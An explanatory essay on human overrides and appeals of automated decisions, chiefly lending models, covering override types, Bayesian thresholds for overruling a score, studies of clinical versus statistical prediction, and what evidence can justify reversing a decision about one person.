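# Overruling automated decisions: what people need to know to override a model or judge an appeal

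## What does it mean to overrule a model?

Overruling a model means replacing its decision or recommendation about a person with a different one. Banks, welfare offices, insurers and courts use statistical models to estimate things such as how likely someone is to default on a loan or commit another offence, and many of them act on the estimate unless an employee intervenes. Lenders call this intervention an override. The affected person can also ask for one afterwards by appealing. Overrides and appeals both exist in the hope that someone who looks at the individual case will catch the model's mistakes.

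Lending is a good example because the process follows fixed steps and bank supervisors have documented its vocabulary.

### From application to decision

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, reconstructed the process for German consumer loans of up to about a million euros, using a roundtable and interviews with 19 specialists, ten of whom worked for lenders. The applicant fills in a form, online or with an advisor at a branch. The bank adds its own records, such as income, spending and account history, and obtains a credit score from an outside agency, usually Schufa. The bank's system calculates creditworthiness from these inputs and shows the result as a traffic light. Front-office staff should generally approve the loan on green and should reject it on red. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the loan officer passes the file to a risk analyst,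 who considers further criteria and decides largely independently.

American practice is similar. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, has a *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024, with text from 2007) that describes score ranges in which a bank's system approves or declines applications on its own. Another supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), says in its examiners' handbook *Credit Card Lending* that most large retail lenders approve high scores automatically, reject low ones and send borderline cases to a person, while small banks tend to treat the score as one consideration among many.

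Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, reduce the automated part to one line of mathematics. They write it in terms of repayment; turned round to speak of default, the lender rejects an applicant when

$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ stands for the inputs, $\hat{p}$ for the model that turns them into an estimated probability of default, and $\tau$ for the cut-off, the estimated risk above which the lender refuses the loan. The tilde is there because the facts on file can differ from the actual facts, and the hat because the probability is an estimate learned from past borrowers.

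People can step in at every part of that line, with very different effects. The applicant and the advisor can enter the inputs correctly or notice when the form has no room for a relevant fact. One banker told Züger and colleagues that online applications have no free-text field, so anything outside the predefined boxes goes unrecorded. Another described a man who had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the system recorded no income for him. Bankers also recalled bypassing the automated process and working through an application by hand, as one employee did for parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. Relevant facts that are hard to record as data are often called soft information.

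Managers choose the cut-off, which the data alone do not determine. According to FDIC (2024), they weigh the revenue from approving more people against the cost of the additional bad loans, and some banks use different cut-offs for different groups of customers. Moving a cut-off changes the outcome for everyone near it, so it is a poor way to correct a misjudgment about one person.

Whoever maintains the model is responsible for the estimate. Many credit scores only rank people by risk, and the bank must work out what default rate goes with each score. The FDIC gives an example in which a credit bureau's chart shows that 1 in 20 customers at a certain score turn out bad, while the bank is seeing 5 in 20. The ranking could still be good even though the actual risk is five times the stated risk. A loan officer at a branch can be misled by this error but can't fix it.

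That leaves the decision itself, which a person can change without touching the inputs, the model or the cut-off.

### Before the decision and after it

An override before the lender issues its decision starts inside the lender. The system refers most of the cases that reach a reviewer (anyone with the power to overrule the model), and a few others get there because an employee notices something. Strictly speaking, the analyst has nothing to override when the system shows a yellow light, because it has recommended neither answer. Staff have to find any new facts themselves, perhaps by talking to the applicant in person or asking for a document. If someone applies online and scores far inside the rejection range, the lender may refuse the application without any employee seeing it. Züger and colleagues point out that such an applicant becomes the only human in the process and is solely responsible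 for entering the data properly.

A rejected person starts an appeal after the decision is issued. People rarely appeal when they get a loan, so the reviewer sees few mistaken approvals, and sees only the rejections that applicants thought worth appealing. The applicant also chooses what to send. The file may now contain evidence that no one at the lender had seen, such as an employer's letter or a hospital bill. It may also contain the applicant's own account of events, which they have every reason to present favourably. If the reviewer grants the appeal, the result is still an override, but it comes from a different process and rests on different information.

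A rejected loan applicant might want to contest the decision or seek recourse, a distinction Huang and Grote (2026) draw in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. An applicant who contests the decision appeals it, arguing that it was wrong and that the lender should revoke it. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the decision and wants to know what to change before trying again. This second applicant can treat the lender as a source of advice, but contesting is adversarial, since the lender may prefer that its errors stay hidden.

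Huang and Grote also distinguish between evidence strong enough to trigger a review and evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. To be able to contest a decision, by their definition, an applicant needs only enough evidence to trigger a review. The reviewer has to establish whether there are grounds to overturn it. They confine their analysis to fully automated decisions for a reason that matters in banks. Once an employee has signed off on the model's recommendation, the applicant has to find out how that employee used it as well as how the model arrived at it. The employee may have made a bad decision despite a sound recommendation, or may already have corrected for a poor one.

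In the European Union, data protection law gives people some right to human intervention in automated decisions. In many other settings, the lender decides whether people can appeal.

### High-side and low-side overrides

Lenders sort overrides by direction. A high-side override rejects someone whose score passes the cut-off, and a low-side override approves someone whose score fails it. The names can be confusing because they refer to credit scores, where a high number usually means low risk. Approving an applicant with a high estimated risk is therefore a low-side override.

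FDIC examiners look at the rate of overrides in each direction. The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off who got credit, and the high-side rate is the share of applicants above it who were refused. FDIC also divides overrides by motive. An informational override happens when the lender learns something that the scoring left out, and the severance case would be an example. A policy override follows a special rule that management has made for certain kinds of application. An intuitional override relies on somebody's judgement instead of the model. An example comes from a business advisor, who complained to Züger and colleagues that a customer can look fine until a colleague in the credit department remembers a default in the same industry and refuses.

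Bank supervisors are somewhat wary of overrides. The FDIC considers a high volume of them "equivalent to having no cut-off score", and the OCC warns that excessive overriding can be a sign of illegal discrimination. But the OCC also treats overrides as evidence that the model may lack important information. Both views are reasonable, because an override can make up for information missing from the inputs, but it can also introduce a prejudice that the inputs were meant to keep out.

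Lenders can learn more from low-side overrides than from high-side ones. A low-side override produces a loan that the borrower eventually repays or doesn't, so the OCC advises banks to compare these loans with the ones that only just passed the cut-off. After a high-side override, there is no loan to track. The employee who refused a customer because of a bad memory of the industry will probably never find out whether the refusal was a mistake.

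### One rejected applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a consumer loan, and the model estimates a 14% chance that she will default. The lender rejects her because its cut-off is 10%. Several missed payments in a row raised the estimate, all during a hospital stay that she can document. The model has no input for hospital stays or any other reason for a late payment.

She did miss those payments, so her record has no error to correct. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from US lenders, also distinguishes wrong data from extenuating circumstances. When its automated underwriting system marks a mortgage "Refer with Caution", its *Selling Guide* says the lender should check for wrong data and for extenuating circumstances behind serious credit problems. If the credit report contains a material error, Fannie Mae's *Erroneous Credit Report Data* (2015) directs the lender to have the data corrected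 and resubmit the case for a new recommendation. If the record is already correct, rerunning the model would only produce the same answer, so the rules allow a person to underwrite the loan by hand when the borrower has extenuating circumstances.

Fannie Mae's *Extenuating Circumstances for Derogatory Credit* (2014) sets a demanding standard of proof. It defines such circumstances as nonrecurring events beyond the borrower's control that cause a sudden, significant and prolonged loss of income or a catastrophic rise in obligations. Medical reports or bills can confirm the event, but the borrower must also show in writing that she had no reasonable option other than to default. A consumer lender need not follow mortgage rules, but the woman with the hospital papers would have to argue in much the same way that her illness caused the missed payments, and that they are therefore a poor guide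 to what she will do next.

An explanation of the model's decision might help her make her case. Two kinds of explanation are common. One, a feature attribution, shows how much each input raised or lowered the estimate. Hers might start from 6%, the estimate for an average applicant, add seven points for the missed payments and two for a short time in her present job, and subtract one for her income, which comes to 14%. She would learn that the missed payments raised her estimate the most, and the reviewer would learn which part of the file to examine.

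A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. To find one, a program searches for the closest version of the applicant's record that gets a different answer. It might report that the lender would have approved her with no missed payments, or with an income $5,000 higher, and both can be true. The income figure is useful for recourse because it gives her a target to reach before she applies again. For contesting the decision, the statement about missed payments is more useful, since it shows the reviewer that the rejection depended on them. Neither explanation mentions the hospital stay, because both describe how the model responds to its inputs and the stay was not one of them.

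An early argument for explanations was that they make appeals possible. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, asked how anyone wrongly refused a loan or parole could argue for a reversal without knowing how the model had reached its decision. They recommended interpretable models wherever "inevitable wrong decisions should be appealable", and suggested using attributions to rank the inputs behind each refusal. It is hard to dispute that people need at least this much to appeal, because an applicant who doesn't know that missed payments counted against her may never think to mention that she was in hospital when she missed them.

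An example in the same paper shows how far the minimum is from being enough. Hall and colleagues trained a model to predict default from a public set of credit card records, and attributions showed that it relied very heavily on the customer's most recent repayment status. To find out whether it relied on this too heavily, they compared its predictions with what customers had done, and found that it often failed to predict on-time payment by people who had recently been late. They judged the model explainable but probably not trustworthy. A reviewer with one file and one attribution cannot make that comparison, because it requires the outcomes of many other borrowers.

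People need more than the authority to change a decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for a person to reduce a system's risks reliably: the power to affect the outcome, knowledge of when and how to use that power, the self-control to carry the action through, and the intention to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise makes the ability to intervene depend on recognising when to do so. A lender can grant the power in a job description, but the knowledge is harder to supply. Züger and colleagues found that bank staff often misunderstood what sort of system they were working with. Some who used it every day called it AI, while their managers explained that it followed fixed rules.

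If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 86 of every 100 applicants rejected with an estimated default risk of 14% would have repaid. A reviewer who approves all 100 has only raised the cut-off, and one who approves some at random can expect 14% of those to default too. The power to overrule is useful only if the reviewer can tell which applicants would repay, and the model's estimate doesn't help with this because it is the same for all 100.

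## How sure should a reviewer be before overruling the model?

A reviewer should overrule the model when the estimated risk, given everything the reviewer knows, is on the other side of the cut-off. For the woman with the hospital papers, the risk of default would have to drop from 14% to below 10%. The reviewer need not be sure that she will repay. At a risk of 9%, about one such borrower in eleven defaults, and the lender should still approve the loan. If she later defaults, the override was still right given what the reviewer knew.

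### The costs behind the cut-off

Suppose the lender earns 500 dollars on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4,500 dollars on one that ends in default. Refusing someone who would have repaid then costs the lender 500 dollars in lost profit. Write $p$ for the probability of default, $C_D$ for the cost of a bad loan and $C_R$ for the cost of a wrong refusal. Approving costs $pC_D$ on average and refusing costs $(1-p)C_R$, so refusing is cheaper when

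$$p > \frac{C_R}{C_R + C_D}$$

With these figures the right-hand side is 500 divided by 5,000, or 10%. A 10% cut-off therefore suits a lender that loses nine times as much on a bad loan as on a wrong refusal. If the two mistakes cost the same, the cut-off would be 50%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) attributes the rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan and notes that the cut-off can vary from case to case if the costs vary. In lending, the costs depend on the terms of the loan. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) calculates the loss from a default as the principal times the share the lender expects to lose, and argues that the interest must at least cover the expected loss. The formula doesn't include the applicant's own loss from a refusal unless managers add it.

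The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that a cut-off derived from costs doesn't guarantee anything about errors when the probabilities are badly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the predicted events happen. A reviewer who starts from a wrong 14% will usually end up with a wrong number, however carefully they weigh the new evidence.

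### How strong the new fact must be

The updating is easiest in odds. A 14% risk means odds of 14 to 86, or about 0.163, and a 10% risk means 10 to 90, or about 0.111. By Bayes' rule, a new fact changes the odds of default like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{default})}{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{repayment})}$$

To lower the odds of default from 0.163 to 0.111, the fact must be about 1.5 times as common among people who repay as among people who default. If it is twice as common, the odds halve to 0.081 and the risk falls to about 7.5%. At the costs above, the lender loses 200 dollars on average by approving an applicant with a 14% risk and makes a little over 120 dollars by approving one with a 7.5% risk.

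A reviewer needs stronger evidence to overrule a more extreme estimate. If the model estimates an 11% risk of default, a fact only 1.1 times as common among people who repay as among people who default is enough to justify an override. At 40%, the fact would have to be six times as common. A sympathetic letter might justify an override in the first case but should hardly matter in the second.

The reviewer has to compare people whose recorded inputs look the same. For the woman in the example, the reviewer needs to know how common a documented hospital stay is among people who missed several payments in a row and later repaid a new loan, compared with people who missed the same payments and later defaulted. The lender probably has no figures on this, so the reviewer has to judge how the two rates compare, which is a different question from whether her story is sad or even true.

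A reviewer can easily count the same evidence twice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who treats an AI system's recommendation as independent of their own information when both draw on some of the same facts, a mistake they call correlation neglect. Suppose the woman's letter stresses her steady income. Steady income may be twice as common among borrowers who repay, but the model has already used her income, so among people with her record the letter might make no difference. A reviewer who halves the odds anyway gets a 7.5% chance of default, approves the loan and costs the lender 200 dollars on average. Amin and colleagues prove that someone who makes this mistake can decide worse after seeing an informative recommendation than after seeing none. Their result is theoretical, but the mistake is a natural one for a reviewer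 who reads the whole file and then the model's output.

### False doubts

Reviewers' doubts about a model's decision usually come from looking at the case, and they seldom have a ratio to work with. A doubt is evidence, and its value depends on how often the same reviewer doubts correct decisions.

Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, meaning that someone with all the obtainable facts would reverse the decision. A fairly perceptive reviewer doubts 60% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the correct ones. The table shows what happens over 1,000 decisions if the reviewer reverses every decision they doubt, both at this error rate and for a group of cases in which 30% of the decisions are wrong.

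| | 10% of decisions wrong | 30% of decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions the reviewer doubts | 60 of 100 | 180 of 300 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer doubts | 180 of 900 | 140 of 700 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy after acting on every doubt | 78% | 74% |

In the first column the reviewer fixes 60 mistakes and makes 180 new ones. To break even, they could doubt at most 60 of the 900 correct decisions, or 6.7%. In general, if the model is wrong in a share $e$ of cases and the reviewer doubts a share $h$ of the wrong decisions and $f$ of the correct ones, acting on every doubt improves accuracy only when

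$$e\,h > (1-e)\,f$$

This reviewer is three times as likely to doubt a wrong decision as a correct one, so overruling the model when in doubt helps only where more than a quarter of its decisions are wrong. That might be true of appeals, if people with good grounds are more likely to appeal. The same reviewer could then improve appeal outcomes but do harm if they checked every decision before it went out. Reviewers also need to be more accurate as models improve. If the model were wrong in only 5% of cases, the reviewer would have to wrongly doubt fewer than about 3.2% of correct decisions.

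These figures weight all mistakes equally, but the lender above loses far more from a bad loan than from a wrong refusal. They also apply only if the reviewer reverses every decision they doubt. A reviewer who instead phones the applicant or asks for a document may still find the mistakes, and a phone call could be well worth making even if such doubts are right only one time in four.

### People against formulas

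In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared a simple formula's predictions about parole with those of two prison psychiatrists. Working with the Illinois parole board, he scored prisoners on 21 factors, such as whether a man had ever held a job, giving one point or none for each. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts the results for 1,000 men. The psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they expected a man to keep to his parole, and 30% and 51% of the time when they expected a violation. The formula did as well as the better psychiatrist on both kinds of prediction, at 86% and 51%. It also gave an answer for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

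The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered comparisons like this in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Clinical prediction here means a specialist's informal judgement, and statistical prediction means applying a rule based on how often things happened in the past. Later reviews support Meehl's conclusion that the rule is seldom worse. Recht reports that in the 136 comparisons reviewed by Grove and colleagues (2000), the rule was ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46%, roughly equal in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that 10% of 48 comparisons favoured the specialists.

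Recht argues that statistical rules win these contests almost by definition, because both sides receive the same recorded facts and the average score decides the winner. Take 100 applicants with identical inputs, 14 of whom will default. Someone who sees only those inputs has no reason to give them different estimates. Suppose they give everyone the estimate $p$, and the penalty is the squared distance between the estimate and what happens (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The average penalty is

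$$0.14(1-p)^2 + 0.86p^2 = (p-0.14)^2 + 0.12$$

The best possible estimate for each of the 100 people is 14%, the group's default rate. The average squared error of 0.12 will remain until someone finds a fact that helps distinguish those who will default from those who won't. So a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs should not be able to improve on its estimate, provided the model has the right rate for every combination of inputs.

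Real models don't fully meet that condition. They may have learned from too few similar cases, or from a population that has since changed. Recht notes that statistical rules quickly become outdated without maintenance, and that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. A person might also notice a pattern in the inputs that the model hasn't learned. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found signs of this in chest X-rays. They compared how well three radiologists and eight algorithms from a public competition detected a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 images, with no information beyond the image. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But among the 148 images in which all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists could partly tell the true cases from the false ones.

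On those 148 images, the radiologists beat every algorithm by the paper's measure, a kind of correlation on which giving every patient the same answer scores zero. The published rates imply that 106 of the patients had the condition and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 patients and wrongly cleared 17, the second 20 and 29, and the third 8 and 7. So if each had overruled the algorithms at every disagreement, the first and third would each have added only one correct diagnosis overall, and the second would have lost nine. The correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may favour human readers a little.

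Some people object to this approach because it judges individuals by group averages. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because his future depends on his own life. The statistician Bradford Hill argued the opposite about medicine in 1952, saying that if every patient were unique, doctors couldn't learn from earlier patients. Likewise, a reviewer who thinks the hospital stay explains the woman's missed payments is relying on what they know about other people who fell ill. Allport was right that the details of a case matter, but the override rule already accounts for them by comparing the woman with people who share both her record and her illness.

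### Broken legs

Meehl's best-known example of a detail that should overrule a formula is a broken leg. A table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but anyone who knows he has a broken leg this Friday should put the chance near zero. A broken leg is rare enough that the table leaves it out, yet it outweighs almost every other fact about him. The hospital stay is also missing from the model, but it is much less decisive, since some people who fall ill remain in financial trouble for years.

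Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at noticing such things, but insisted that somebody should count how often they are right when they say a case is different. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues did this in *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020) for 259,571 people under US federal supervision. Probation officers fill in a 15-item tool that places each person in one of four risk levels, and they can then change that level. They did so for 10.6% of people, almost always upwards. About half of these changes followed official policies, mostly one that allowed officers to place people with sex offence convictions at the highest level. The other half, 13,228 cases, rested on the officer's own judgement and required a written justification.

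Cohen and colleagues measured how well the levels predicted new arrests over two years, before and after officers changed them. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again had a higher level than a randomly chosen person who wasn't. Ties count as half, so a coin toss would score 0.50. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.56 for everyone whose level changed, and from 0.67 to 0.63 for those whose level officers changed using their own judgement. The second result is the fairer test of whether people can spot broken legs, because the first includes policy overrides, which applied a general rule.

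The officers' reasons suggest why their judgement didn't help. They cited substance abuse most often, in about a quarter of the discretionary cases, and criminal history in about a tenth. The tool already covers both. The officers seem to have mistaken ordinary risk factors for exceptional ones and counted them a second time.

Closer supervision could explain part of the result. If officers watch someone more closely after raising their level, they may prevent the arrest that would have proved them right. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15% under both the old and the new levels, but the two rates had to match because they cover the same people. In a Canadian study by Guay and Parent (2018), which Cohen and colleagues also summarise, staff changed the level for 237 of 3,646 people, and prediction got worse for those 237. Extra supervision is a less convincing explanation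 for that result, because most of the changes lowered the person's level.

### Testing for knowledge the model lacks

None of this proves that experts know nothing beyond the model's inputs. They can have useful extra information and still be less accurate than the model if they handle the rest of the evidence badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of an expert who sees one fact that is in the model's inputs and another that isn't, but notices only whether each is good or bad, not how good or bad. The model can be more accurate because it uses its one fact precisely, but its estimate would still improve if it were properly combined with the expert's opinion.

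To find out whether real experts are like this, they designed a test that compares people who have identical inputs to the model. They tried it on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine inputs, including blood tests, pulse and blood pressure, to rate such patients from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score leaves out some things a doctor can ask about, such as blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely.

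The test works as follows:

1. Pair up patients whose nine inputs match. Any model that uses only these inputs must treat the two alike.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions to admit or discharge.
3. Count the mistakes across all the pairs, and compare the total with the number of mistakes the doctors really made.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times. If the doctors know nothing relevant beyond the nine inputs, their real decisions should do about as well as the shuffled ones.

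Among 1,000 identical pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions could change the number of mistakes in only 44, because in the rest the two patients had the same outcome or the doctors had made the same decision about both. The swap added mistakes in 42 of the 44, and none of 1,000 random shuffles did better than the doctors' real decisions. The doctors were evidently using something that the score left out.

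Yet the doctors were less accurate than most simple rules based on the score. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. A decision counted as correct if an admitted patient went on to need urgent treatment, die or return within 30 days, or if a discharged patient did not. Admitting only patients with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and admitting only those above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. Part of this gap comes from caution. The doctors sent home only about 1% of the patients who had one of these bad outcomes, whereas the most accurate rule would have sent home 27% of them. A hospital that considers a missed bleed much worse than an unnecessary admission might well prefer the doctors' decisions to that rule.

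A hospital can't use the test to learn which doctors to trust, or for which patients. In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups with identical inputs, and most groups contained only a handful of people. When they grouped patients by total score instead, the doctors' decisions still carried information at most scores, including those just above and below the recommended cut-off. Fairly modest evidence is enough to change a decision near the cut-off, so this result is encouraging for overrides. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that combining a person's opinion with a model's can guarantee an improvement when their errors are negatively correlated. A reviewer who finds the same cases difficult as the model does has less to offer,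 even if they are just as accurate overall.

A lender would find the matched-pairs test harder to run. The hospitals could see whether a discharged patient came back, but a lender can't see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It could ask reviewers to record their opinions of some applicants and then approve those applicants regardless, or it could approve a few rejected applicants at random and see who repays.

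## What evidence shows that a decision about one person is wrong?

A rejected loan applicant can't prove that she would have repaid, so she can only offer evidence about how likely she was to repay or how the lender reached its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal: incorrect inputs, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant facts the model didn't consider. They also argue that common explanations of a model's output can't justify a reversal on their own, even when the applicant correctly spots something odd in them.

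### Two senses of a wrong decision

Recourse requires an applicant to become a better risk before the lender should approve her. If she contests the decision instead, she claims that she was already a good enough risk, so only the decision has to change.

If she contests the refusal, she can mean that the lender was wrong about what she would do or about what her inputs warrant. Let $y$ be 1 if she would default and 0 if she would repay, and let $p(x)$ be the true default rate among people with her true inputs $x$. Freiesleben and colleagues call a refusal normatively incorrect if she would repay ($y = 0$), and epistemically incorrect if her inputs don't warrant it ($p(x) \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is the cut-off).

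A decision can be wrong about what a person would do but right about what their inputs warrant, or the reverse. Suppose a model accurately estimates that 100 loan applicants each have a 14% risk of default, and the lender refuses them all. The lender is wrong about the 86 who would have repaid, but right about what all 100 applicants' inputs warrant. If the model overstates the risk and the true default rate for such people is 6%, the lender misjudges the inputs of all 100, including the six who would have defaulted.

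A lender that refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10% accepts that it will turn away many people who would have repaid. A refused applicant can therefore show that the lender broke its own rule with evidence that people with her record default at a rate of 6%, but not by arguing that she would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues take the lender's aims and cut-off as given and ask whether the decision follows from them. They do so because few of these disputes reach a court, and in a negotiation a lender can hardly reject a standard that it set for itself.

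### Incorrect inputs

Suppose the lender's file lists the woman with the hospital papers as having started her job four months ago, when she has been there for four years. Someone has to run the model again to find out what it would estimate from the correct record. In her feature attribution, the short time in the job added two points to the 14%, but subtracting them may not give the right estimate, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. Subtraction gives 12%, which is still too high. If missed payments count for less in people who have held a job for a long time, the new estimate might be 9%.

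Freiesleben and colleagues want loan applicants to have what-if access, meaning they can choose a limited number of alternative records and see the model's estimate for each. If an applicant can prove that the corrected values are true, and they reverse the decision, she has a strong case. The argument assumes that the model gives the right decision on the true record, so the different decision it gave on the false record was wrong. The lender could object that its model also makes mistakes on true records, but that would cast doubt on the model it uses to refuse people.

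What-if queries are weaker evidence when she enters false values. For example, she could enter a record without missed payments and see the estimate fall to 7%, but she did miss payments.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, warn about a related tool, the online simulator that shows people how a new credit card or loan would change their credit score. Someone who tries a few changes on a complex model will tend to settle on the simplest rule that fits the results, such as that one input matters most and always moves the score in the same direction. The rule may be false, and the tool may "do more to placate than elucidate". The danger is greatest for people who want to learn how the model works in general. An applicant with one documented correction needs only the model's result with that correction, not a general rule.

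An applicant can't contest a mistake in her file unless she knows about it. The file might list an old employer, count a debt twice or include a court judgment against somebody with the same name. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has recorded her debt-to-income ratio wrongly. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision, would alert her if it gave the ratio she needed, because she could work out that hers was already below it. But the explanation might describe a different change. Huang and Grote propose showing applicants the record and asking them to confirm it, which is simpler and catches errors that nobody would think to query.

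In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a broader right to test a decision by running up to 50 queries on the version of the model that made it. If changing a detail that shouldn't matter alters the result substantially, the person has grounds for an appeal and the organisation must justify the difference. The limit should make it harder to map the model and game it, and Huang and Grote add that unlimited queries could expose private information. An organisation could cheat by making the test version behave better than the live one, as carmakers have done in emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced audits to catch this.

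Stewart also coded 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained some evidence about how the system treated people, and in 1 of the 11 where they had obtained none. They failed in all four cases where they had received a detailed explanation but no such evidence. Stewart cautions that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so the gap in success rates is weak evidence of what access to such evidence would do for everyone else. The coding probably also widens the gap, because a borderline case counted as having access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that tend to have a better case anyway.

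### Models that disagree

Training a model involves choices that the data don't determine, such as the random numbers used to start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues regard such models as equally justified if they come from the same selection process and meet the same standard of performance. They argue that the conflicting predictions are a basis for contesting a decision unless a lender has a good reason to prefer its own model.

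Suppose the lender's process yields 20 equally good models and it picks one at random. For the woman, 7 of the 20 would approve and 13 would reject. If her inputs warrant approval, the 13 models that reject her are wrong, or 65% of them. If her inputs warrant rejection, the 7 models that approve her are wrong, or 35%. Either way, the model that the lender picks has at least a 35% chance of deciding her case wrongly. In general,

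$$P(\text{error}) \ge \min\{P(\text{approve}), P(\text{reject})\}$$

where the probabilities refer to a model drawn at random from the process. The proof assumes that her recorded inputs are correct. If the 20 models are only a sample of those the process could produce, 35% is an estimate of the bound and tends to come out too low.

The bound applies before the lender picks a model, so it does not mean that her rejection has a 35% chance of being wrong. By the time she appeals, the lender has picked a model that rejects her, and the rejection is wrong only if her inputs warrant approval. The proof covers both the case where they do and the case where they don't, but it does not show how likely each one is.

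Suppose the models split 7 to 13 on each of 100 applicants, and the inputs of 20 of those applicants warrant approval. If the lender picks a model at random for each applicant, the average results are as follows.

| | Inputs warrant approval | Inputs warrant rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 7 right | 28 wrong |
| Model rejects | 13 wrong | 52 right |

The lender makes 41 mistakes, which is consistent with the bound of 35. But 28 of them are approvals, which nobody appeals. Of the 65 people it rejects, it is wrong about 13, or 20%. If none of the 100 had inputs that warranted approval, the lender would still make 35 mistakes, but every rejection would be correct.

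So Freiesleben and colleagues go too far when they list multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that warrant reversal. The woman can fairly say that her rejection was partly due to chance, since seven equally good models would have approved her. That is a good reason for someone to examine her file, but it isn't enough reason to lend, because in the example above, approving everyone with the same split would be a mistake in 80 cases out of 100.

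The disagreement also matters more when the estimates are far apart. The models might all put her risk between 9% and 11%, just either side of the cut-off. Little money is then at stake, because at the costs in the running example, lending to someone with an 11% risk loses 50 dollars on average. But if the estimates range from 3%, where the lender makes 350 dollars on average, to 30%, where it loses 1,000, the data provide little information about people like her, and a reviewer has much more to gain by looking for new facts. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to select the models without regard to the applicant's own record, which also makes it harder to choose ones that happen to agree.

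If all 20 models reject her, the bound is zero, but they can still all be wrong because they learned from the same data and lack the same facts. In the X-ray comparison by Alur and colleagues, all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung in 42 patients who didn't have one.

### Evidence the model never considered

None of the 20 models has an input for hospital stays, so rerunning them can't tell the woman whether her illness should change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call a new fact $e$ overruling evidence if it moves the true risk to the other side of the cut-off. For a rejected applicant this means

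$$p(x) > \tau \quad \text{but} \quad p(x, e) \le \tau$$

where $p(x,e)$ is the default rate among people who share both her inputs and the new fact. The hospital stay would qualify if it lowered her risk from 14% to 7.5%. The rejection would then be right given her inputs and wrong once the reviewer adds the papers.

Freiesleben and colleagues defend reversal here with the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1947. Under this principle, people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that, if estimates are perfectly accurate, using more facts never leads, on average, to more wrong decisions about what people would do. But the proof gives equal weight to a bad loan and a wrong refusal, which suits only a cut-off of 50%.

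At a 10% cut-off, better evidence can increase the number of mistakes. If 100 applicants each have an 8% risk of default, the lender approves them all, and eight default. Then a new fact divides them into 50 people with a 4% risk and 50 with a 12% risk, so the lender refuses the riskier half. It now makes two bad loans and refuses 44 people who would have repaid, which is 46 mistakes instead of eight. Yet its profit rises from $10,000 to $15,000, because one bad loan costs it as much as nine wrong refusals. Leaving aside the cost of collecting the evidence, the theorem holds at any cut-off if it refers to the expected cost of mistakes instead of their number. Lenders gain from extra evidence in this sense, but applicants as a group may not.

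For one applicant, the bigger obstacle is that nobody has a model of $p(x,e)$. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the applicant then has to explain why the new fact shifts her chance of repaying enough to change the decision, and that this often becomes a negotiation. Their theorem assumes that someone combines the old and new evidence perfectly, which the federal probation officers who changed risk levels on their own judgement evidently didn't do.

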